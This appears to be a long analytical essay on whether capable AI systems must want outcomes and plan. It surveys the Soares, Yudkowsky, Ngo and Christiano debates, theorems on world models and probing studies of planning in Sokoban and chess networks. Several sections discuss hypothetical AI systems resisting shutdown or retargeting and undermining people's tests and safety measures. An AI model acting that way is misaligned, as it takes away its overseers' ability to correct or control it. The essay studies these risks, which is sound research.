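Soares says the connection between long-horizon ability and wanting feels "almost tautological" to him. If a long-horizon task means one where a system must reach a particular outcome despite obstacles, then a system that reliably succeeds wants that outcome by definition. The conclusion is then certain, but it adds nothing to the observation that the system succeeds.

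This sense of wanting also applies very widely. A thermostat keeps a room near 20°C as the weather changes, so it counts as wanting that temperature a little. Soares says that a chess program shows a certain kind of wanting, because it steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent moves. These conclusions are less odd than they sound, because he treats wanting as a matter of degree.

The inference about shutdown doesn't follow from the meaning of "want". A chess engine can respond to any legal move, but it does nothing about a person reaching for the plug, because it models only the board. A system that runs a company would have a much broader model of its surroundings, so it is easier to believe that its skill at removing obstacles would extend to a person trying to shut it down. That is still a prediction about how the skill generalises.

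A later review of the post restates its main insight by saying that investors and people who worry about AI are describing the same fact. Investors regret that AI can't found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did, while people who worry about AI are relieved that it doesn't seem to try hard to accomplish long-horizon goals by itself. If engineers fix this limitation for investors, they will also remove the reason for that relief.

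The reviewer nevertheless opposed including the post in a selection of the year's best, partly because it ignores known ways to avoid the problem it describes. An AI might want to finish a project but want even more strongly to act with integrity. Its desire to finish might take a form that never makes betrayal attractive. Or people might decline to build autonomous systems for such tasks and keep humans in the loop instead.

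### From the planner to the plan

Ngo proposed a system that only writes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to choose which plans to show. If it chooses plans that would lead to high-scoring outcomes if people followed them, it selects for those outcomes before anyone acts.

He gave the example of a superintelligent system that designs nanomachines. He saw no obvious difference in safety between the system sending DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and people reading the sequences and retyping them into an email. He said that asking for a planner that doesn't select for consequences was asking for "nonwet water".

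In his notes, Soares imagines a start-up plan that succeeds almost every time, whoever carries it out. Such a plan would have to include ways of noticing trouble and getting back on course. It might also include superhuman methods of finding competitors' psychological weak points. Soares argues that the plan would be frightening even if nothing resembling an agent had written it.

Soares compares a plan of this kind to a laser, because its parts all work in the same direction. Getting the beam to a distant target means correcting for fog and mirrors along the way. But people also want to be able to shut the system down or change its aim, so they need a plan that corrects for every kind of interference except their own. He thinks this is a very unnatural thing to ask for.

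John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, makes the argument by counting plans, according to Raymond Arnold's paraphrase of their conversation in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* He considers a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He expects most of the promising plans to involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. He expects most of those plans to acquire resources in ways that conflict with human values, because specifying human values takes much more information than specifying an effective way to pursue a goal.

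Each extra bit of information that a plan must get right halves the share of plans that qualify. If respecting human values took ten bits beyond what a working plan needs, one working plan in 1,024 would be acceptable. A batch of 100 working plans would then have about a 9 per cent chance of including an acceptable one. The ten-bit figure is illustrative, but it shows why Wentworth disagrees with people who expect perhaps half of an AI system's 100 plans to be reasonable. Arnold adds that a person checking the plans might not be able to tell which ones were harmful.

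The blogger Veedrac makes a similar point in the essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. On this view, a system is dangerous because of the strength of its search, and an agent is one form the danger can take.

Wentworth's count is less decisive than it looks, because real systems don't draw evenly from all the plans that would work. A language model that learned from human writing will tend to propose the kinds of plans people write about, such as drug trials, and would never propose most of the plans Wentworth counted. This tendency may not help much if the task needs a plan that no human would think of.

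Yudkowsky is mainly interested in that case because, he says, the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find the plan. He offered Ngo an example of a perfectly safe planner for saving the world, a one-line program that printed an instruction telling Ngo to save it.

Ngo objected in a comment on Arnold's post that the same argument fails for chess. He also applied it to solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure in every case, but he was prepared to accept it for the galaxy, so its structure alone doesn't show whether it holds for cancer.

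Another commenter suggested that a task becomes dangerous when it is both difficult and entangled with the real world. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why the threshold should be where the commenter put it rather than at tasks half or ten times as tricky. A third commenter granted that nobody knows where the threshold is.

In the dialogue, Ngo also described a planner that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal and returns a plan. He wanted to distinguish a system that reasons about consequences from one that chooses its own outputs to achieve something. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was coherent and might be somewhat safer. But if someone gives it the actual state of the world as its hypothetical situation, it becomes the dangerous kind of system that Ngo was trying to avoid. This requires no change inside the planner, and one line of code outside it would be enough to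 make it act.

That is a good reason to guard such a planner closely, but it doesn't show that the planner is already an agent, at least under the definitions that require a system to act on its plans. Under those definitions, it becomes an agent when someone adds the line of code.

### How far understanding can outrun agency

Ngo thinks AI systems could understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic. He uses "agency" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. He therefore rejects one of Soares's main supporting claims, that evolution produced capable humans by giving them goals they pursue despite obstacles.

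Ngo's explanation is that humans had to survive in harsh surroundings, and that their societies rewarded those who sought power. The genome also passes on very little knowledge, so each generation must relearn almost everything. None of this applies to a network trained on scientific data. Evolution hardly selected humans for science, so Ngo expects it to be considerably easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that matches him at taking over the world.

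Ngo suggested that a system trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might become very good at interpreting the results but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky was not reassured, and recalled a language model that was trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens, or word fragments, and then handled passages of about 4,000. Ngo didn't find a tenfold increase surprising and said he would be only a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

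Yudkowsky's broader reply is that some skills come together whether or not anyone wants both. A system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because the colour has almost nothing to do with driving. He thinks the reasoning behind scientific research and the reasoning behind gaining power overlap in much the same way. He says that people who don't know what two tasks have in common will systematically overestimate how easy it is to build a system that can do one but not the other.

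Ngo answered that ignorance can also produce the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to treat them as one thing. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortex would be more likely to assume that any mind must both see and hear. Each had identified a real bias, but neither could show that it was distorting the other's judgement.

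Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to the root of their disagreement when they discussed how much a system needs to understand about its own effects on the world. Ngo thinks a system can have a little of this understanding or a lot, depending on its training. Yudkowsky thinks the amount matters less than what a system needs in order to have any. He compares this to making mRNA vaccines in the sixteenth century, when producing one would have been almost as hard as producing a vast number.

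Yudkowsky repeatedly denied claiming that separation was impossible. With enough knowledge, he said, people could build a system that drove only red cars. He was predicting what training would produce first, before anyone had that knowledge. When Ngo pressed him on how he knew, he said he wasn't sure he could explain it, and suggested that people might need something like homework exercises to see the pattern. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky was putting too much trust in one very abstract idea. The objection is fair, because Yudkowsky offered mostly analogies to readers who didn't already see the pattern.

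### Answering a question without wanting the answer

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied under Soares's post that it overstates the link between long-horizon ability and wanting things. He agrees that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but he doesn't think long-horizon ability is the reason. Calling long-horizon ability without such wanting a contradiction or an extreme surprise looks "really wrong" to him.

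His objection starts from a system that is good at identifying which action would maximise some quantity X. It is unclear whether the system wants X, because it may answer just as well about a different quantity, Y. Suppose that every morning a scaffold prompts a language model for the action that would most increase a shop's profit, and then carries out the answer. The shop stays in business for six months despite bankrupt suppliers and burst pipes. Then the owner changes one word in the prompt, from "increase" to "reduce". If the model's answers are just as competent, it is hard to maintain that the model wanted profit.

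One defender of Soares replied that the model and scaffold together did want the target. The combined system kept returning to it despite obstacles, which is all the definition requires. The post claims that long-horizon ability correlates with wanting, and its title doesn't mention wanting that is hidden or impossible to control.

Christiano replied that language models with the right prompts already wanted things in this sense, so it was difficult to see what Soares meant by saying that they didn't. He also thinks that the argument for danger uses "want" in two senses. A system that completes a long task may, by definition, have wanted to complete it, but that definition doesn't imply that the system will undermine people's tests and safety measures. Arguments for that conclusion depend on people being unable to control or test what the system wants, whereas the shop's owner can change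 the target by editing the prompt.

The defender is right about the scaffold, and whether the system "wants profit" depends on where its boundary is drawn. But Christiano is right that this settles very little about risk. Once both sides accept the behaviourist definition, the important questions are where the target is stored, who can read it and who can change it.

Another commenter imagined an AI that works on a project for six months while people rate each hour of its work by how useful that hour's actions look for the final objective. The AI might learn to aim only at a good rating for the current hour. It would then be myopic, and the long-term direction would come from the raters' judgement. The commenter compared this to a company whose employees try to please their managers, and accepted that training this way might be less efficient than training directly on the final result. The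 reply was that the employees do want something, because they want to satisfy their bosses, who in turn want to satisfy their own.

Another comment reconstructed how this arrangement might break down. People spend time on each obstacle they handle themselves, so they have a reason to hand more of the work to the combined system. If they do this often enough, they may end up with a dangerously powerful system even though none of its neural networks has goals about the world. The commenter thought strong forces also pushed the other way.

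In Christiano's own account, a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently goes with it. This could happen even if the system's tasks all last a few minutes. The account also explains why training matters so much to the dispute. One commenter who sided with Christiano admitted that the reassuring picture would fail if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning and an agent got most of its power from that training instead of from its prompts and scaffold.

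Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has predicted that AI systems will carry out long tasks without having goals that hold across situations. Such a system might work persistently to open a shop on Monday and to close one on Tuesday. It would satisfy Soares's definition on both days, even though its target had changed. Turner's prediction and Soares's main claim could therefore both be true, but the inference that the system will resist people who change its instructions would lose most of its support. The record of long-running AI systems is more direct evidence on this than the comments are.

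### Carlsmith's reasons for expecting agentic planning

Carlsmith expects something similar, but he doesn't claim that hard tasks *require* a system to pursue a target. He gives three reasons for thinking people will end up with systems that plan agentically and have strategic awareness.

The simplest reason to expect people to build agents is that agents are useful. People want many things done that involve acting in the world over a long period, and a system that can make its own plans and carry them out saves them the trouble. This reason would hold even if Ngo and Christiano were right about everything. A language model that only writes business plans may be possible, but a shop owner would often prefer one that also orders the stock. Because this reason depends on what people choose, laws or changed incentives could weaken it.

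In his argument from available techniques, Carlsmith grants that a system without agentic planning could in principle do a given task, but argues that the most efficient way to build a system for the task might still produce an agentic planner. For instance, training one general agent and adapting it to many jobs may be cheaper than building a separate tool for each. This depends on the state of engineering, so it could be true for one generation of AI and not for the next.

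Agentic planning might also be a by-product of sophistication. Developers might train a system for some other purpose and find that it had learned to plan because planning helped. Of Carlsmith's reasons, this is the closest to Soares and Yudkowsky's arguments, and it shares their main uncertainty, which is what training produces. But it is a more modest claim, because it requires only that training is likely to produce planning, not that planning is the only way to succeed.

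## What the theorems prove about world models

Carlsmith's expectation that training will produce planning is a forecast, as are most of the claims Ngo and Yudkowsky exchanged. The claim that capability needs a consequence model is narrower and easier to state mathematically. Researchers have been trying to prove it for more than fifty years.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that a regulator needs a model is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room. Engineers often model a system before they design its regulator. This had been treated as optional, but Conant and Ashby claimed it was necessary. They wrote that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with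 the system, meaning that the two have matching structures. They added that a brain must therefore learn by modelling its surroundings, to the extent that it keeps its owner alive successfully and efficiently.

The proof supports much less than this. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that it only shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Such a policy always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby then count the policy itself as the model.

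If a greenhouse has shutters that keep out the weather completely, the simplest regulator that holds the temperature steady leaves them closed in sun, rain and snow. This policy is a model of the weather under Conant and Ashby's definition, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) concludes that the definition is so permissive that their theorem provides no evidence that an agent needs an internal model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper may be the most misleading he has ever seen on a math paper.

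Several people have tried to repair the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends it to systems whose outcomes are partly random, but does not address the shutters example. Wentworth's version adds an information bottleneck, a limit on how much information can pass through the regulator, and gives conditions under which the best minimal regulator must reconstruct the system internally. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove instead that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings. This result is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and concerns how we may describe a system more than what the system contains.

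### Agents that can achieve many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind study agents that must achieve many different goals in the same environment, which is more demanding than keeping something steady. They prove that anyone who can question such an agent can work out how the environment behaves.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. For every state, action and possible next state, there is a fixed probability that taking that action in that state leads to the next one. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other if it makes enough moves. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities to within some margin of error. With a good enough estimate, one could simulate the environment.

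A simple goal is to reach some state, or to take some action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can follow one another in a fixed order, and the depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also allow alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot does better to look for the engineer.

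The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that can also take account of everything that has happened so far. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy:

$$P(\text{goal achieved by the agent})\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\times P(\text{goal achieved by the best policy})$$

This must hold for every goal up to depth n, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at each one at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent would. The definition does not restrict how the agent works internally or how it was trained, so a planner, a neural network and an enormous lookup table could all satisfy it.

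Under these assumptions, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each probability with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with P = 0.3, the error is at most about 0.097 when n = 51 and δ = 0.1. For a much worse agent, with δ = 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.29. If that agent can handle goals of depth n = 501, the limit falls to about 0.092. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can sometimes achieve very long goals must have learned an accurate model, even if it usually fails.

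This is true for a fixed failure rate, but in practice failures tend to build up over a long task. Suppose an agent does 99 per cent as well as the best policy on each sub-goal and the shortfalls multiply. At depth 51 it succeeds about 60 per cent as often as the best policy, and at depth 501 less than 1 per cent as often. The limit on the error for P = 0.3 then reaches its minimum of about 0.108 at around 100 sub-goals, so attempting longer goals doesn't by itself imply a better model.

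The agent may also know very little about rare events. If P = 0.001, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0067, more than six times the probability. The error is zero for anything certain or impossible. In the network of five junctions, one could therefore recover exactly which road leads where from a driver who was good at multi-stage journeys, but not the travel times, because these goals have no deadlines.

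### The either-or question

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice that depends on P. For example, suppose a delivery robot at the foot of an icy ramp has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the top on each attempt, and returns to the foot between attempts. It also has a green button and a red one. Its goal is either to press green and then reach the top at most k times in ten attempts, or to press red and then reach the top more than k times in ten.

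After the robot presses a button, it can only keep trying the ramp. The choice of button is therefore the only one that matters, and the best button depends on k.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Red |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |
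| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Green |

An optimal robot switches from red to green at k = 3. Someone who doesn't know P can look for the switch, divide 3 by the number of attempts and get an estimate of 0.3. The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since an optimal robot would switch at the same point for any P between about 0.26 and 0.35. More attempts would narrow the range.

The estimate from a good but imperfect robot can't be far off either. At k = 2, pressing green would give the robot a 38 per cent chance of success, while pressing red would give it 62 per cent, so a robot with a failure rate δ below 0.38 has to press red. It also has to press green at k = 3. With δ = 0.9, it could switch anywhere from k = 1 to k = 5, so the estimate would be poor.

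Each attempt has two sub-goals: getting back to the ramp and then getting the right outcome. Pressing the button adds one sub-goal to the total, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. This explains the 2 and the n − 1 in the formula. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

The theorem looks less surprising once one sees that its goals are close to bets on how often something will happen. An agent that reliably wins such bets must contain the frequency in some form. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, note that succeeding at this class of goals is equivalent to modelling the individual probabilities. They also find the class unnatural. A real delivery robot, for example, has no use for the goal of reaching the top at most twice in ten attempts.

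Richens and colleagues have a partial answer. The proof needs only a small number of these goals, and they think many other sets of tasks would probably lead to the same conclusion, but they leave identifying those tasks to future work. Until then, the theorem applies to agents that are general in a specific technical sense, and it doesn't show that an AI system that can run a business is general in that sense.

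### A test in a small environment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then questioned them using goals of depth 10 to 600. They used a simpler kind of question, in effect asking whether the agent would rather try for a given number of successes in a row or a given number of failures in a row.

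| Training steps | Average error at depth 10 | At depth 100 | At depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ equals 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities because the agents did well on average.

However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one built an explicit model from its training data and used it to work out its answers. The test of the extraction method was fair because the method had access only to the agents' choices, but the result is not evidence that agents trained without an explicit model develop one. Researchers have looked for that evidence inside trained neural networks.

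The error that remains at great depth probably comes from the agents' limited experience. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 steps provide about 100 observations of each. If something happens 20 per cent of the time, an estimate from 100 observations will typically be off by about 0.03, which is roughly the error in the last row of the table. Deeper questions recover the agents' estimates more precisely, but they don't make those estimates more accurate.

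### Agents that look one step ahead

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about myopic agents. A myopic agent has only goals that must come true immediately after its first action. Even if it is optimal for every one of them, its policy puts no limit on the value of any single probability.

The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects, so any set of choices is optimal. The probability of a given outcome could be anything from 0 to 1, as long as it is the same for every action. The agent's choices therefore don't let an observer rule out any value.

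A myopic agent still ranks its actions, but its choices reveal only the order of their chances of success, not the size of those chances. If the robot's goal is to be upstairs after one move and it chooses the ramp over a goods lift, the ramp must be at least as likely to get it there. The chances could be 0.3 and 0.2, or 0.9 and 0.89, or equal.

Richens and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that no procedure can even partially determine the probabilities from a myopic policy. The robot's choice rules out some combinations, such as 0.3 for the ramp and 0.5 for the lift, although it can't narrow down either probability separately.

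The theorem shows that perfect performance on one-step goals doesn't require a world model. A myopic agent may still have one, so training a system for short horizons doesn't guarantee that it won't learn a world model.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always knows what state it is in. Neither is true of most real systems. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

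An agent that can choose at random must now have a failure rate below one half. A robot that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always do at least half as well as the best policy, yet its choices would carry no information about the ramp. Below that threshold, the robot has to favour the better button whenever the difference between the two is large enough. The guarantee is also weaker. With P = 0.3, depth 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.18, compared with 0.097 for a deterministic agent.

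Cifuentes proves that the result extends to hidden states, even if every state looks identical to the agent. Surprisingly, even a robot that sees the same grey blur everywhere must contain a map of the building. To meet the goals in the proof, the robot needs knowledge only to choose which button to press. After that it can wander at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually try the ramp as often as necessary.

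Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on defining goals by the robot's actual location, which means the robot may achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals referred to what the robot observes, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The result is correct, but it provides little evidence about what a real system with poor sensors needs to know.

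Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, make the more natural assumption that one can reset the environment and recreate the same history, and so question the agent repeatedly from the same position. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts its *observations*. The resets can be approximate. Accepting a situation close to the intended one adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of questions needed.

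Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal need only offer two alternatives, such as succeeding once on the ramp or failing several times in a row. If P = 0.3, an optimal robot prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (probability 0.24). These two choices show that P is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

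For δ below one half, the error with such goals shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the general bound. This partly answers the complaint that the original theorem demands too much, since the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals, although those goals are still bets on frequencies.

### How much a single goal reveals

Harwood and colleagues consider an agent with only one goal, which is to collect as much reward as possible. They ask how much an observer who knows nothing about the environment would learn from seeing the agent's policy and being told that it is optimal. If there are N states and m actions, the answer is

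$$N\log_2 m\ \text{bits}$$

For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. There are 5^20 possible policies, or about 95 trillion. Harwood and colleagues show that each policy is uniquely optimal in an equal share of possible environments, apart from a negligible set in which two policies tie. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in 95 trillion.

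The shares are equal by symmetry. If two policies take different actions in some state, swapping the effects of those actions gives an environment in which the second policy does as well as the first did in the original. The result therefore requires the observer to start with no expectation about which action does what. It also assumes that the agent sees the state, has no memory and never acts at random.

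Forty-six bits is far less than a full model of the environment would take. An environment of this size has 1,900 independent probabilities, and writing them down to one decimal place would take more than 2,000 bits. The painted arrows to E carry even less information, at most about five bits, because there are only 36 ways to point one arrow along a road at each of the other four junctions. An agent with one goal needs some information about the world, but much less than it would need to simulate it.

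The number of bits doesn't depend on the horizon either, so the measure can't distinguish a far-sighted agent from a short-sighted one. An agent that maximises reward over a single step carries the same 46 bits as one that maximises it for ever, provided the single step might begin in any state. This fits the theorem on myopic agents, since an order among actions is information even though it doesn't bound any individual probability.

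### New goals and new surroundings

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem in 2024. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, which represents what affects what as well as what tends to happen.

The two theorems together imply that coping with new surroundings takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a robot records every minute whether a lamp is on and whether the room is bright. The lamp might light the room, or a sensor might switch the lamp on whenever the room is bright. Both arrangements could produce the same frequencies of each combination of lamp and brightness for each of the robot's actions. A robot that knows those frequencies can pursue any goal about lamps and brightness equally well under both. But if somebody removes the bulb,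 the robot needs to know whether the lamp was lighting the room to predict whether the room will go dark.

A system that met Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent across a wide enough range of changes would nearly meet the 2024 theorem's condition, and would need a causal model. The mouse on the ice in their example meets the definition without meeting such a demanding condition.

### Containing a model and planning with it

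Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. One delivery robot might plan by storing the number 0.3 and calculating its chances before pressing a button. Another might look up the answer on a printed card that says to press red up to k = 2 and green from k = 3. Both press the same buttons, so the theorem applies equally to both.

The lookup-table objection to the claim that capability needs planning therefore still stands, as does the usual reply that the table would be too large. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals in the original theorem grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a robot that had to be ready for all of them would need an impossibly large table.

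Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that nobody can avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. They infer that where learning an accurate model is infeasible, no agent can be sure of generalising to long tasks, and it will have to learn as it goes. But model-free training could still be the best way to produce a general agent, since the resulting policy may contain a model that nobody designed.

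They hope that people could extract such a model and use it to check an agent's plans for safety. This is attractive because the guarantee improves as agents become more capable, but it is still far from practical. Even the environment with 20 states has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome to ask about, and a system that runs a shop faces far more states than anyone could list.

### Model, goal and policy

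Richens and colleagues place their result in a triad in which any two of a model, a goal and a policy can be used to find the third, at least in part.

| Given | Procedure | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Model and goal | Planning | Policy |
| Model and policy | Inverse reinforcement learning | Goal |
| Goal and policy | Richens and colleagues' method | Model |

The five junctions illustrate each. Given the map and the destination E, Dijkstra's algorithm produces the arrows. Someone with the map and the arrows can infer that the destination is E, because every arrow lies on the quickest way there. Someone without the map who knows that the arrows show the quickest way to E can infer that going from A through C takes no longer than going through B.

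The last inference, like most of these kinds, is incomplete. Recovering the whole model requires observing the agent pursue several goals. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, may require observations of the agent in several environments to recover the whole goal.

A policy alone is a poor guide to an agent's world model or goal. Classical theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, assign beliefs and preferences to anyone whose choices are consistent enough. But Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign a model and a goal even to a policy that acts entirely at random, and such a policy needn't have learned anything about the world.

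A model alone doesn't determine a goal. A complete table of probabilities for the delivery robot is as neutral between goals as the road map is between destinations. In all of these theorems, the goal comes from outside. Richens and colleagues give their agent a series of goals, and Harwood and colleagues fix the reward function in advance. They prove that success at given goals implies having information about the world, but there is no corresponding proof that having this information implies having a goal.

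A system that has a perfect model and pursues no goal is therefore formally possible, although a user may be able to give it a goal just by typing in a destination.

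## Experiments on neural networks that were not built to plan

The theorems do not show whether a capable policy plans with the model it contains. To investigate this, researchers can train a neural network on a hard task without giving it a planning procedure, then look for planning in its behaviour or in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Most of this work uses puzzles and board games, where the right moves are easy to check.

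### Thinking time in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner can't be moved again, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on levels with four boxes. It learned only from reward, which was 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. The network had a memory and repeated its internal computation three times before each move, but they gave it neither the rules nor a search procedure. It solved 99 per cent of new levels. A network with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent after the same amount of training.

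Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They reasoned that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from few examples and do better with more time to think. To test the effect of time, they made the trained network waste up to ten moves at the start of each level, which would not help a rule that simply maps positions to moves. The network's performance improved by about 5 per cent on medium-difficulty levels, each of which a smaller network had failed ten times.

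Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels, but it was much slower. A larger version of the network solved 80 per cent of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94 per cent in ten hours.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a close replication of the training. The benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps. It then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed it for those. But a network might also use extra time to refine rules of thumb, so this behaviour doesn't prove that it plans.

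### Reading a plan from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. They say a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under the influence of those plans.

The researchers started with a guess about how the network might store a plan. For every square, they asked whether the player would push a box off it later in the level and, if so, in which direction the next such push would go. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. They asked a similar question about the player's own movements.

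The network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. To find out whether those numbers contain the answers, Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier:

1. They ran the network on 3,000 levels and recorded the numbers for each square.
2. They labelled each record with what happened on that square later in the level.
3. They gave the probe 32 weights for each of the five answers. It multiplies a square's numbers by the weights for an answer, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. Training adjusted the weights to make the picks match the labels.
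4. They tested the probe on 1,000 further levels and compared it with a probe that received the board instead of the activations.

The probe that read the activations did far better. It has only 160 weights, so it could hardly be solving the levels itself. The network's activations must already carry information about later pushes.

The probe's outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. They resemble the painted arrows at the five junctions, except that the network produces a new set for every level. Several paths grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When Bush and colleagues kept the network from moving for five turns, the arrows predicted its later actions steadily better.

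The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. In some levels, the arrows first trace an obvious route that won't work and then switch to a longer one that will. One would expect this from a system that checks its plans, but the evidence rests on examples that the researchers interpreted by eye.

### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the apparent plan and watched what the network did.

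As a simplified example, suppose each square had two numbers instead of 32, and one square's numbers were 2 and 0.5. If the probe's weights for "right" are 1 and 0, and its weights for "never" are 0 and 2, then "right" scores 2 and "never" scores 1, so the probe predicts a push to the right. The researchers then add the weights for "never" to the square's numbers, which become 2 and 2.5. "Never" now scores 5 and "right" still scores 2, so the probe predicts that no box will leave the square.

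They did this in 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route, and in another 200 where a box could be pushed along either. The network normally chooses the short route. They added the weights for "never" along that route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random weights of similar size.

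| Layer changed | Player takes long route | Same, random weights | Box takes long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The stored paths therefore affect behaviour over a whole series of moves. They also developed alongside the benefit from thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million, and copies with more readable plans tended to benefit more from extra thinking time.

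*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses this kind of network further. It describes the network as holding a plan in particular channels of its memory and extending the plan with small filters.

This is the best evidence that training alone can produce planning, since the network was trained only on reward. It is less clear how common the result is, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board, which makes it a convenient place to store a route. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network of a different design, and in a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic system can learn to plan in a generic environment.

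### Look-ahead in a chess network

The network in Leela Chess Zero normally guides a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version doesn't.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Chess researchers count each player's turn separately, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

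To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed the position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They ran the network on both positions, then reran it on the original with the activations for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered position. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, the original activations had carried information needed for that choice.

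In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the third move's destination cut the odds of the right move by a factor of about 6.6 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Replacing those for any other square had a much smaller effect, equivalent at most to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent, except for the altered square and the first move's destination.

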